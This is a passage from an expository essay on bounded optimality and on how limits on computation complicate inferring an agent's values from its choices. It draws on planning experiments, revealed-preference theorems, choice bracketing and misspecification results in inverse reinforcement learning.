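An essay published by Edge proposes bounded optimality as a better standard for people too. Deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use, it points out, if the decision takes more than a few seconds. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have turned this standard into a method for explaining how people think. They call a mental shortcut, or heuristic, resource-rational if it is the best one the brain can run once its costs are included:

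h* = argmax (E[utility | h] − E[cost of running h]), taken over every heuristic h that the brain can run

Resource-rational analysis starts from a problem that people face and an assumption about which mental operations they can use and how much time and effort those take. The researcher derives the best strategy under these assumptions, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions where the two differ. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* describes the aim as deriving models of people's strategies from the assumption that they use limited cognitive resources rationally. People may save effort by ending a search early or by planning with a simplified picture of the problem.

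Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) made planning visible by having people click to see what lay ahead. In their first experiment, 95 volunteers moved a cartoon spider through a web for points. Each of the 16 places it could reach hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, a volunteer could uncover values by clicking, starting next to the spider and working outwards, but each click added a three-second wait. The researchers treated each click as a computation with a fixed penalty, estimated that penalty separately for each person, and computed the best possible policy for clicking and stopping.

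The volunteers earned 0.92 fewer points per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have earned. They explored a route that was the most promising at that point in 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The optimal policy did so in between 74.6% and 100% of its clicks, and more often when clicks cost more. Volunteers who clicked less also stuck more closely to the most promising routes, as the model predicted. The optimal model fit 45 volunteers best, while some version of the simple rule "explore the most promising route first" fit another 41 better.

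The later experiments changed where the large gains and losses were. When these were at the start of each route, people tended to check the first step of several routes. When they were at the end, people followed one route to its end, or usually looked at the end points first if the rules let them click anywhere. A planner that adapts its shortcut to the environment accounts for all of these patterns, while no single shortcut does. In seven of the eight environments, the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than flexible combinations of known heuristics.

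However, when clicking was unrestricted and large values could lie anywhere, people worked forwards from the spider more often than the optimal model did (92.4% of clicks, compared with 75.5%). The task also made planning easier, because revealed values stayed on the screen and there were few places to consider. These results are good evidence that people adapt their planning to its costs in small problems with quick feedback, but much weaker evidence that they do so when choosing a career.

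### Deciding how to decide

If thinking is an action, the agent apparently has to decide whether to think, and before that whether to think about whether to think. Bales encountered the same regress in the argument against calculating the consequences of every act. Bounded optimality avoids it by using his distinction between a standard for judging choices and a procedure for making them. It is a standard for judging the agent's program, and the agent only has to run that program. Evolution, learning or a designer may have chosen the program, and it can be the best one for the machine even if nobody has proved that it is. However, an agent that wants to improve its program has to use the one it already has, which may not lead it to the best one.

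Optimal metareasoning is also hard to compute. The spider's web has only 16 hidden values, but planning which to uncover involves more than four billion states. Even Russell and Subramanian's simple task of ordering ready-made rules takes exponentially many steps in the worst case if the method can learn about the deadline only by looking up its probability at individual times.

Approximations can help. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) had a program learn an approximate value of computation from experience. The program performed close to optimally on three kinds of problem, including planning, and in a simulated emergency its benefits outweighed the time it spent on metareasoning. People must also use some approximation, but probably not the one-step rule, which earned little in the spider experiments and predicted people's clicks badly.

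In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises the problem that calculation never seems rational. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left, with expected utility 4, or right, with expected utility 6. She can also calculate which is better and then go that way, but calculating lowers her utility by 1. Since she will still end up going left or right, the expected utility of calculating is a weighted average of 4 and 6, minus 1. That is at most 5, while going right straight away gives 6. Whatever the numbers, the best direct act has a higher expected utility than calculating.

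Schwarz considers two replies. The first is that calculating is a way of reaching a decision, so it should be compared with other ways, such as trusting one's instincts, and not with going left or right. He is not convinced, because someone at a fork seems able to go left, go right or sit down and calculate. If she had to pick a way of deciding before she could act, she would presumably need a way of picking that too, and the regress would return.

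The second reply appeals to logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian would already know the result of any calculation, so an agent with a reason to calculate is not an ideal Bayesian, and it is no longer obvious that she should maximise an expected utility computed from her probabilities. The chess player is such an agent, since her analysis was worth 0.2 only because her probability of 40% was incoherent.

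Bounded optimality solves part of this problem. V averages what a program achieves over a range of environments, whether or not the agent has probabilities or they are coherent. V determines which program would be best for the chess player to run, but it does not give her a sound way to weigh her own 40%. For that, she needs something like the theory of bounded agents that Schwarz thinks is still missing.

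### Costs chosen to fit

A theorist who is free to set the penalties for thinking can make any behaviour look rational, by assigning a large enough penalty to every program except the one the agent ran. Murawski and Bossaerts' volunteers, for instance, kept working on their knapsack problems long after their selections had on average stopped improving. A theorist could call that optimal by supposing that they enjoyed the puzzle, and could have called giving up early optimal by supposing that they found it tiring.

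The claim that people use their minds efficiently is empty unless something other than the behaviour it explains constrains the assumed costs of thinking. An experimenter can impose a cost, such as the three-second wait, or estimate it from some choices and use it to predict others. Callaway and colleagues fitted their models to some of each person's rounds and tested them on the rest. The optimal model had to explain both where people clicked and when they stopped, using one main adjustable number, the cost of a click, and a few others for random error.

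The preference for working forwards is harder to explain as efficient planning. The researchers added it to the models after seeing that people had it, and predictions improved considerably. They suggest that working backwards takes more mental effort, or that people bring the habit from ordinary life, where they often have to go forwards to discover what is reachable. Either may be true, but the experiments did not measure that effort separately. Until someone does, the preference only describes what people did and does not support the idea that their planning is efficient.

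### Predicting mistakes

With the penalties for computation set this way, an observer can use the standard to predict where an agent will make mistakes. In the two mazes, the blue exit is worth 6 and the orange exit 10. Suppose the agent's hardware can run only programs that search to a fixed depth, with a penalty of 0.5 per step. Searching one step finds only the blue exit. Searching two steps also finds the orange exit in maze A, and searching five finds it in both mazes. Searching three or four steps carries a larger penalty than searching two and finds nothing new.

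| Search depth | Expected utility if 10% of mazes are like B | Expected utility if half are like B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

When mazes like B are rare, the best program searches two steps and mistakenly takes the blue exit in every maze like B. An observer who knows how much effort searching takes and how common each kind of maze is will expect this mistake in maze B but not in maze A, whereas random errors in carrying out a choice would occur in both. Once more than 37.5% of mazes are like B, searching five steps becomes worthwhile and the mistake should disappear. If it persists, the agent may value the orange exit less than the observer thought, searching may take it more effort, or it may still be running a program that suited the old mixture of mazes.

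## What choices reveal when exact maximisation is intractable

An observer has to know how much effort searching takes to predict the mistake in maze B, but economists often have only a record of what somebody bought and at what prices. They usually interpret such a record by the method of revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she likes the first at least as much as the second. This assumes that she picks the best bundle she can afford. The assumption is partly testable, because if she always picks the best bundle, the preferences inferred from her purchases will never contradict each other.

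The shopper with 10 to spend does contradict herself. She still uses the greedy algorithm, which takes the items with the best value for money first. This time there is a fourth item, D, and some prices change overnight.

| Item | Worth to her | Monday's price | Tuesday's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 3 |

On Monday she buys A, and the 4 she has left won't buy anything else. On Tuesday B and C are better value than A, so she buys those two and has nothing left. If each choice was optimal, Monday's implies that A is worth at least as much to her as B and C together, and Tuesday's implies that B and C together are worth at least as much as A and D, which would also have cost 10. Both can be true only if adding D to A makes her no better off, but D is worth 1 to her. Her values are the same on both days, yet no utility function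 that ranks A and D above A alone makes both purchases optimal.

An observer who saw only Monday's purchase would notice nothing wrong, because that purchase is rationalisable on its own. A utility function different from hers would make it exactly optimal.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a record of purchases is rationalisable as long as it avoids such contradictions. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) sets out the theorem for goods that a consumer can buy in any quantity. Let x_t be the bundle she buys at time t and p_t the prices then, so that p_t·x_s is what bundle x_s would have cost at time t. She reveals a preference for x_t over x_s if x_s would have cost no more than x_t at those prices, and a strict preference if it would have cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP,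 rules out any cycle of these preferences that includes a strict one. By Afriat's theorem, a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase optimal. If the function did not have to be increasing, every record would be rationalisable, because a function that gives every bundle the same value makes any purchase optimal.

The proof builds such a function from the record:

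U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)]

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought at time t, and λ_t is the utility of each extra unit of spending at the prices at time t. Each purchase gives an estimate of the utility of any other bundle x, and U(x) is the lowest of these estimates. If the choices satisfy GARP, suitable numbers u_t and λ_t exist.

Suppose a consumer buys 4 apples and 1 loaf in a week when apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2. The next week the prices are the other way round, and she buys 1 apple and 4 loaves. She spends 6 each time, and each week the other week's bundle would have cost 9, so the record contains no contradiction. Setting both u_t to 0 and both λ_t to 1 gives

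U = min(apples + 2 × loaves, 2 × apples + loaves) − 6

This function makes both purchases optimal, but it also implies that in the first week she would have been just as happy with six apples and no bread. Her own utility function might assign that bundle a much lower value, and she would still have made the same purchases.

### An easy utility function for every consistent shopper

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010), in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, proved that if any utility function rationalises a consumer's record of choices, so does one that she could maximise in polynomial time. So although the consumer's problem is NP-hard in general, assuming that she can only solve tractable problems does not rule out any record that satisfies GARP.

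Afriat's formula defines the utility U of a bundle as the lowest of several linear estimates. Maximising U on a budget therefore means finding the affordable bundle whose lowest estimate is highest. When goods come in any quantity, this is a linear programme that maximises a number z no greater than any of the estimates, and computers can solve linear programmes in polynomial time.

Goods that come only in whole units can make the consumer's problem as hard as the knapsack problem, but a simple construction still works. It starts with any increasing utility function that rationalises her recorded purchases, and uses it to rank the bundles she bought from worst to best, with the empty bundle at rank 0. A new function V then gives each bundle y the highest value of r + k/(k + 1) over all ranked bundles that y contains, where r is that bundle's rank and k is the number of units y has beyond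 it.

Maximising V is easy. The extra units never add as much as a full rank, so she buys the highest-ranked bundle she can afford and spends what is left on the cheapest good. If two bundles tie, she picks the one that leaves room for more extra units. V also fits the record, because if she could have afforded some ranked bundle plus extra units, the original function puts what she bought at least one full rank above that bundle, and the extra units cannot make up the difference.

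The construction assumes a finite record, a fixed price for each unit, and a consumer who always prefers more and whose purchases are limited only by her budget. It involves no risk. *Complexity and economics* (2011), a short article on the result, concludes that behaving in a rationalisable way is easier than solving the corresponding optimisation problem.

V is unlikely to be anyone's own utility function. It describes a consumer who, at new prices, goes back to an old favourite and spends her change on whatever is cheapest. Someone who used V to shop on her behalf could serve her badly, even though it fits every purchase she has made. A consistent record therefore doesn't show that she solved a hard problem, or that the function she seems to maximise is hers. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an ambiguity of this sort remains even when the observer knows the agent's complete policy.)

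### Many risky decisions at once

Limits on computation have much stronger consequences when an agent faces many risky decisions whose results combine. The economist Modibo Camara (2020), in *High-Dimensional Decision Theory*, uses the example of an insurer with n clients. Each client offers a contract, and the insurer accepts or rejects it. Client i then brings in a transfer z_i, which may be negative and depends on something uncertain, such as the severity of the wildfire season. The insurer's utility depends only on the total:

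u = log(c + z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n), where c is a positive constant

Suppose c is 20 and there are two clients. The first contract brings in 6 in a dry year and loses 5 in a wet one, the second does the opposite, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. With logarithmic utility, the insurer prefers two equally likely totals to a certain one if their product is greater than the square of the certain total. Accepting only one contract gives 26 or 15, and 26 × 15 = 390 is less than 20 × 20 = 400, so each contract is worth rejecting on its own. Accepting both gives 21 in either kind of year, which is better than 20. To find this out, the insurer must consider the contracts together, and with 100 clients there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

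Choice bracketing means deciding such questions separately or in limited groups. Bracketing is narrow if each decision ignores all the others. Narrow bracketing saves a lot of work, since 100 separate yes-or-no decisions involve only 200 options.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks what an agent's choices can look like if they are both consistent with expected utility and tractable. Choices are consistent with expected utility if some continuous utility function makes all of them optimal. They are tractable if some program could make them in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Both requirements apply to the agent's whole choice rule, which must cover every choice between two lotteries and every menu that lets the agent make each of n decisions independently of the others.

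Camara's first theorem applies to agents who treat the decisions as interchangeable, as the insurer does when it doesn't care which client a dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, such an agent's choices can meet both requirements only if they maximise a sum, f(z₁) + f(z₂) + … + f(z_n). An agent who maximises a sum can decide about each client separately, so its choices look exactly like narrow bracketing. If its utility also depends only on total income, f must be a straight line, which makes the agent indifferent to risk.

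The light-bulb puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose each of many bulbs is wired to two switches, and a host picks one bulb at random. The agent chooses a position for each switch, which pays 1 if that position lights the chosen bulb and 0 otherwise. If the agent cares only about its largest payment, its expected utility is the fraction of bulbs it lights. Maximising expected utility therefore means lighting as many bulbs as possible, which is NP-hard even with two switches per bulb. Camara adapts the payments so that a similar reduction works for every interchangeable utility function that isn't a sum.

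When decisions are not interchangeable, a few connections between them don't make maximisation intractable. A consumer may want sunscreen in one city and a winter coat in another. She can plan her purchases for each city separately and then choose the city. Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing, and proves under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that all tractable choices consistent with expected utility look like some version of it. The connections must stay sparse. We can draw a line between every two decisions that the utility function doesn't treat separately, then delete decisions and merge connected ones. The largest group we can produce this way in which every member is connected to every other must grow no faster than the logarithm of n.

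### What the insurer gives up by being consistent

An insurer that cannot compute the best set of contracts might settle for a rule that guarantees a decent fraction of the best expected utility. Camara shows that such rules exist, but that none is consistent with expected utility.

An example based on the proof shows how badly a consistent insurer can do. There are 98 clients and 100 equally likely states of the world, and c is 1. Each client offers a choice of two contracts. The separate contract pays 1 in one state, which is different for each client. The shared contract pays 1 in the same two states for every client. An insurer that maximises any increasing sum takes all 98 shared contracts, since each pays twice as often as a separate one. It then earns 98 in two states and nothing in the rest.

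The greedy rule goes through the clients in order. At each step, it takes account of the contracts already chosen and assumes that every remaining client will bring the worst possible transfer, which is 0 here. It picks shared contracts for the first two clients. For the third, another payment in each of the two states that already pay would add 2 × log(4/3) = 0.58, while a payment in a new state would add log 2 = 0.69, so the rule picks the separate contract for that client and for every client after that.

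| Rule | Shared contracts | Separate contracts | Expected utility | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | 98 | 0 | 0.092 | 13% |
| Greedy rule | 2 | 96 | 0.687 | 100% |

With 998 clients and 1,000 states, narrow bracketing gets only 2% of the best possible result. Deciding in groups doesn't remove the problem. If the groups are small enough to keep the choices tractable, the insurer still treats many clients separately from one another, so a menu like this one can still lead to poor results. As n grows, the guaranteed fraction of the best possible result falls towards zero.

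The greedy rule does not always find the best combination. For instance, it would reject both the wet-year and dry-year contracts. But it always gets at least half the best expected utility if the utility function has diminishing returns, never falls when a payment rises, is quick to compute and equals 0 at the worst outcome. The last condition matters because adding a large constant to every utility would bring any rule close to 100% of the best expected utility without changing any choice.

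The theorems rest on three conjectures of different strength. In the two stronger ones, the agent may use advice of polynomial length that depends only on the size of the problem.

| Result | Unproved assumption | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tractable, consistent choices look like narrow bracketing | P ≠ NP | The agent treats decisions as interchangeable |
| Tractable, consistent choices look like dynamic bracketing | 3SAT takes exponential time, even with a hint | None |
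| No tractable, consistent rule guarantees a fixed fraction of the best | No polynomial-time method solves 3SAT, even with a hint | The agent's own utility function is increasing, treats decisions as interchangeable and grows clearly more slowly than n |
| The greedy rule guarantees half | None | The four conditions on utility given above |

The logarithm grows slowly enough for the third result. For rules that treat all clients alike, P ≠ NP is enough to establish it.

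### From the theorem to the insurer's values

The consequence for anyone trying to infer the insurer's values depends on four premises:

1. The insurer's utility is the logarithm of a constant plus its total transfers.
2. It has to decide in polynomial time, however many clients it has.
3. No polynomial-time method solves 3SAT, even with a hint.
4. It prefers a rule that guarantees half the best expected utility to one that guarantees no fixed fraction.

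The first three imply that no rule the insurer can use both satisfies the axioms of expected utility and guarantees any fixed fraction of the best achievable value. Together with the fourth, they imply that the insurer will choose a rule that violates those axioms. An observer may then call it irrational, although it is serving its values better than an insurer that obeyed the axioms could.

The first three premises also imply that if the insurer's choices do satisfy the axioms, the utility function they reveal is a stand-in for the insurer's actual one. If the insurer brackets narrowly, considering each decision separately, it will choose as if it didn't care whether its losses all come in the same year, even though that may be what it cares about most.

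The fourth premise is the easiest to question, because a guarantee concerns the worst menu, which an insurer might never face. Camara's answer relies less on worst cases. An agent can take any tractable rule that satisfies the axioms, run the greedy rule as well, and use whichever answer has the higher expected utility. The combined rule never does worse than the original on menus of separate decisions, still guarantees half, and still runs in polynomial time. It also violates a basic axiom of revealed preference. The greedy rule's own violation is less striking, because it breaks only the continuity axiom, by giving earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones.

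Camara gives another reply in *Tractable Choice* (2023), which is that worst cases matter because of how rationality is defined. A program that picks the best option on 99% of menus and a worse one on the rest can be tractable, but it doesn't maximise expected utility, because that requires the best option every time. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also limits what an observer can conclude from it. An insurer that gets 99% of menus right violates the axioms, but nearly all its choices are accurate evidence of its values.

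### Bets on a hard puzzle

An agent with limited computation can violate the axioms with only three options. MacIver, in *NP-hardness in preference elicitation*, describes bets on whether a logical formula has a solution. Suppose the formula is a huge light-bulb puzzle, and the bets are as follows:

- Bet 1 pays $10 for certain.
- Bet 2 pays $11 if one particular setting of the switches, printed on the ticket, lights every bulb.
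- Bet 3 pays $12 if any setting does.

Checking the printed setting takes almost no effort, but solving the puzzle would take far more than $2 worth of effort. The agent thinks a solution is about as likely as not to exist. Suppose the printed setting does light every bulb.

When offered bets 2 and 3, she takes 3, because it pays more whenever 2 pays anything. When offered 1 and 2, she checks the printed setting, sees that it works and takes 2. When offered 1 and 3, she has no setting to check, so she takes the certain $10. She therefore chooses 3 over 2, 2 over 1, and 1 over 3. When offered all three, she checks the printed setting and takes bet 3. If bet 2 is removed, she switches to bet 1, even though she hadn't chosen bet 2.

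All she wants throughout is more money for less effort. Her choices form a cycle because the ticket for bet 2 gives her a possible solution, much as Mary's remark gave John a bundle he had not considered. A defender of the axioms can say that she learned something, so she was not the same decision-maker each time. If she had checked the ticket before anyone offered her bets 1 and 3, she would have taken bet 3. But a logically omniscient agent would learn nothing from the ticket. To apply the axioms to her choices, an observer has to know what she had worked out before each one.

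### Why the two theorems are compatible

Echenique and colleagues found that computational limits do not rule out anything a utility-maximising consumer might do, while Camara found that they rule out most utility functions. The first result starts from a finite record of choices, so the theorist is free to decide what the consumer would have done at all other prices, and the function V relies on that freedom. Camara's theorems start from a complete choice rule. Because the rule includes every choice between two lotteries, it fixes the utility function except for its zero point and scale, and the theorist cannot substitute one that is easier to maximise.

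In Camara's framework too, a finite list of choices is always tractable, since a program can store the best answer to each menu on the list. Computational limits apply only to how choices vary across an unlimited range of menus.

When every payment is certain and more is always better, an agent facing many separate decisions just takes the largest payment in each. Under risk, it may also need to know which payments arrive together. Suppose the insurer can choose between a payment from exactly one of two clients, whatever happens, and an even chance of payments from both or neither. If it treats the clients alike, any utility function that adds up a separate term for each client gives these options the same expected utility. An insurer that strictly prefers the first is therefore not maximising such a sum. If P ≠ NP, it cannot maximise expected utility on every menu in polynomial time, so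 it will either sometimes take far too long or sometimes choose inconsistently, though the theorem does not show on which menus this happens.

### Bracketing in experiments

People do bracket, sometimes at an obvious loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine making two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of those asked, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in each case.

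Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested more directly how people group their decisions. Participants divided money between risky investments, divided money between other people, or shopped for goods whose value the experimenters had set. Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing (treating each decision separately), and 0–16% made choices consistent with considering all their decisions together. Many fitted neither pattern. After an adjustment for the range of choices each model allows, narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants.

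This is the behaviour that Camara's theorem predicts for tractable and consistent agents, but it is weak evidence for the theorem's explanation. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, which anyone can compare. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows with the number of decisions, so it cannot be what stopped people from comparing the combinations here. They may have followed a habit that makes sense in ordinary life, where there are too many decisions to combine, or they may have answered the questions as presented. Camara cites experiments that link bracketing to the complexity of the choice and to cognitive ability, and others that link it to framing. A sharper test would keep the presentation fixed and check whether people bracket more as the number of decisions grows.

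Camara also considers the objection that people are not Turing machines, the idealised computers of complexity theory. The theorems need only the weaker assumption that people cannot quickly solve problems that no known algorithm solves quickly. That is easy to accept, since volunteers in the knapsack experiments often missed the best selection from a dozen items. The theorems also require choices to be consistent with expected utility, which is less plausible as a description of people. Someone who brackets in one situation, combines decisions in another and is swayed by wording in a third may have no single utility function, real or stand-in, behind her choices.

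Bracketing can mislead an observer about people's values, whatever causes it. In Ellis and Freeman's shopping experiment, the experimenters set the value of the goods. An observer who did not know this and assumed that participants had considered all their purchases together could have inferred the wrong values from the narrow bracketers' choices, or found that no values fitted those choices.

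## Treating mistakes as random noise

An observer who assumes that every choice is optimal will misread narrow bracketers and chess players who blunder. The simplest correction is to assume that an agent tends to choose better actions over worse ones but makes random mistakes. The Boltzmann model turns this into a formula. If Q(a) is the true value of action a, meaning the utility the agent can expect if it takes a and acts optimally from then on, the probability that it takes a is

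P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), summed over every action b open to the agent

The parameter β, which is never negative, measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. For a given β, the relative odds of two actions depend only on the gap in their values. If β is 0.5, an action is 2.7 times as likely as one worth 2 less and 7.4 times as likely as one worth 4 less, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

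Every action has some probability under every goal, so a single losing move can no longer make an observer certain that a chess player wants to lose.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives a version of the argument that also assumes that the odds depend only on the gap in value and that better actions are more likely. Let ψ(d) be the odds in favour of an action worth d more than its rival. If a is worth d₁ more than b, and b is worth d₂ more than c, then multiplying the odds of a over b by the odds of b over c gives the odds of a over c:

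ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd). The argument needs at least three actions, because with two, as in the mazes, other functions of the gap would also satisfy the assumptions.

Several other assumptions lead to the same formula. An agent follows it if it adds independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each action's value and takes the action with the highest total. It also follows the formula if it maximises expected value plus 1/β times the entropy, or randomness, of its policy. This gives the most random policy among those with the same expected value, which suits an observer who knows roughly how well an agent does and wants to assume nothing else about its mistakes.

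One derivation resembles a theory of limited thinking because it penalizes the agent for departing from a default policy, such as choosing at random, with 1/β setting the strength of the penalty. However, the penalty depends only on how selective the agent is, so being right nine times in ten incurs the same penalty in an easy maze as in a hard one.

The formula is easy to compute with, and it became the standard error model in inverse reinforcement learning. Language model developers also use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, when they fit a reward function to people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

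Pitis points out that an agent's choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of its values. An agent with a β of 0.5 and a gap of 4 between the values of its options behaves the same as one with a β of 2 and a gap of 1, so an observer can't distinguish weak preferences from poor reliability by choices alone.

The other property is that the formula counts near-copies of an option as separate options. Pitis gives the example of eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. If a maze had ten doors to the blue exit and one to the orange exit, the formula would predict that an agent with a β of 0.5 who valued orange at 10 and blue at 6 would choose a blue door 58% of the time. A common remedy is to group similar options and apply the formula first to the groups and then within them.

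### The two mazes again

The agent that searches three steps ahead goes right in maze A, to the orange exit it values at 10, and left in maze B, to the blue exit it values at 6. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of going right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4β))

in both mazes, because the true values are the same in both. If β is 0.5, this is 88%.

An observer who doesn't know the values has to fit them to the record of one right turn and one left turn. If p is the probability of going right, the probability of that record is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. For p to be one half, either the gap in value or β must be zero. The observer concludes that the agent is indifferent between the exits or that it acts at random, and both conclusions are false.

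The Boltzmann model allows for some kinds of difficulty. Mistakes become more likely when the options are closer in value or more numerous. If the best action is worth 1 more than each of its rivals and β is 3, the agent chooses it 95% of the time against one rival and 50% of the time against twenty. But the formula doesn't include the number of steps an agent must search to discover what an action is worth.

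Watching the agent for longer can make matters worse. Take an observer who thinks at first that the agent is equally likely to value orange at 10 and blue at 6, or the reverse, and who assumes a β of 0.5. If 30% of the mazes are like A and the rest are like B, the evidence builds up as follows:

| Mazes watched | Times right | Times left | Odds that the agent prefers blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | About 3,000 to 1 |
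| 20 | 6 | 14 | About 9 million to 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | More than 10³⁴ to 1 |

Independent random mistakes would average out over a hundred mazes, but an agent that always stops searching after three steps makes the same mistake in every maze like B. The observer counts each repetition as new evidence.

The observer could notice that something is wrong. If the agent visits each maze ten times, it goes right every time in A and left every time in B. If it were equally likely to go right in both, the chance that ten rights and ten lefts would split this way between the mazes would be about 1 in 185,000. But fitting β and the values only finds the best explanation the model allows, and does not test whether that explanation fits the behavior well.

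### An essay that Alice puts off

Other systematic mistakes have a similar effect. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulate an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. She finds the work tedious but wants the paper finished, and she puts it off until the last day. An optimal agent would write the paper on the first day or never.

The observer assumes that Alice is optimal apart from an unknown amount of Boltzmann noise. After six days of waiting, the observer is very confident that finishing the paper is worth less to her than the work it takes. When she writes it on the ninth day, the observer's estimate of that worth jumps back almost to where it started, because her whole record now looks like noise. A second observer, who allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the immediate future, never becomes confident that finishing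 is worth so little to her.

An observer who picks the model that best predicts behaviour can still make such errors and infer the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her correctly on 99% of days. One who understands her goal, but is slightly wrong about how she pursues it, may do worse. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that the details of how she works could still reveal her goal.

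### Which errors are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors in the observer's model are harmless. They assume the observer has unlimited data and therefore knows the agent's whole policy. They use two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

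| Observer's model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is optimal | None | The ranking is out of reach even if the model is correct |
| Agent follows the Boltzmann model | Any, as long as the agent's most likely actions in each state are the optimal ones | Only a wrong value of β |

Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works whatever pattern the agent's mistakes follow, as long as the agent gets each decision right more often than it makes any particular mistake. This supports using the model on easy problems. The condition fails in maze B, where the agent is most likely to go left, which is a mistake. The theorem also assumes that the agent has some chance of taking every action, which is not true of the agent in the mazes. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement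 Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, suggests that many methods don't need this assumption.

The stronger standard matters more when computation is limited. An observer who wants to help an agent may also be unable to compute the optimal policy, and must then choose among suboptimal ones. To do that, the observer needs to know how those policies rank, and the Boltzmann model guarantees the right ranking only if the agent follows the formula for some β.

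Observers also have to assume how much the agent discounts the future and what its actions lead to. Skalse and Abate prove that a mistake about either can produce the wrong optimal policies, whether the observer assumes optimality or Boltzmann noise. For example, if an agent values a reward one step away at 90% of its size, a loan that gives it 90 now and takes 100 at the next step is worth nothing to it. An observer who assumes 91% calculates that the loan is worth −1, and if the agent seems indifferent to it, infers that something else about borrowing must be worth 1. For a loan a million times larger, this imaginary benefit is a million.

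### How much damage a small error does

Real agents never fit a model exactly, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred reward grow as the fit worsens. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Only a wrong β remains harmless. An arbitrarily small mistake about discounting can produce a distance of 0.5, which they describe as very large, and an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce a distance close to 1.

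The result about small changes in policy is easy to see when an agent is nearly indifferent. If β is 0.5, an agent who values orange at 0.01 more than blue goes right 50.1% of the time, and one with the opposite preference goes right 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in the recorded frequency therefore reverses the inferred preference. Because the distance measure ignores the size of the stakes, this reversal counts as a complete failure, even though a nearly indifferent agent loses almost nothing by it. But an unreliable agent who cares a great deal would produce the same frequencies, so the observer cannot tell from the choices whether the mistake is trivial or serious for the agent.

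Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that tiny errors in the model can lead to huge errors in the inferred values, but their example is contrived. It involves a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. They then prove that, under certain conditions,

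expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The average is over the states the person visits, and the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The main condition is strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least an amount c as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once increasing a parameter has made an action less likely, increasing it further must not make the action more likely again.

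They tested the relationship in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft on a pad. In one test, they recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then tried to infer the pad's position from this behaviour, starting with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually replacing it with the imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved.

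Skalse and Abate object that the difference between two sets of reward parameters is a poor measure of whether the reward functions rank policies alike. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, which is seldom true of real data, and do not establish how often log-concavity holds. The first two objections matter little in the Lunar Lander test, where the only unknown was the position of the pad, but they would matter for an observer trying to infer everything a person values. The third matters for agents with limited computation. In maze B, for example, the agent goes left whatever the orange exit is worth to it, so its probabilities don't curve at all and the bound does not apply.

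### When mistakes help the observer

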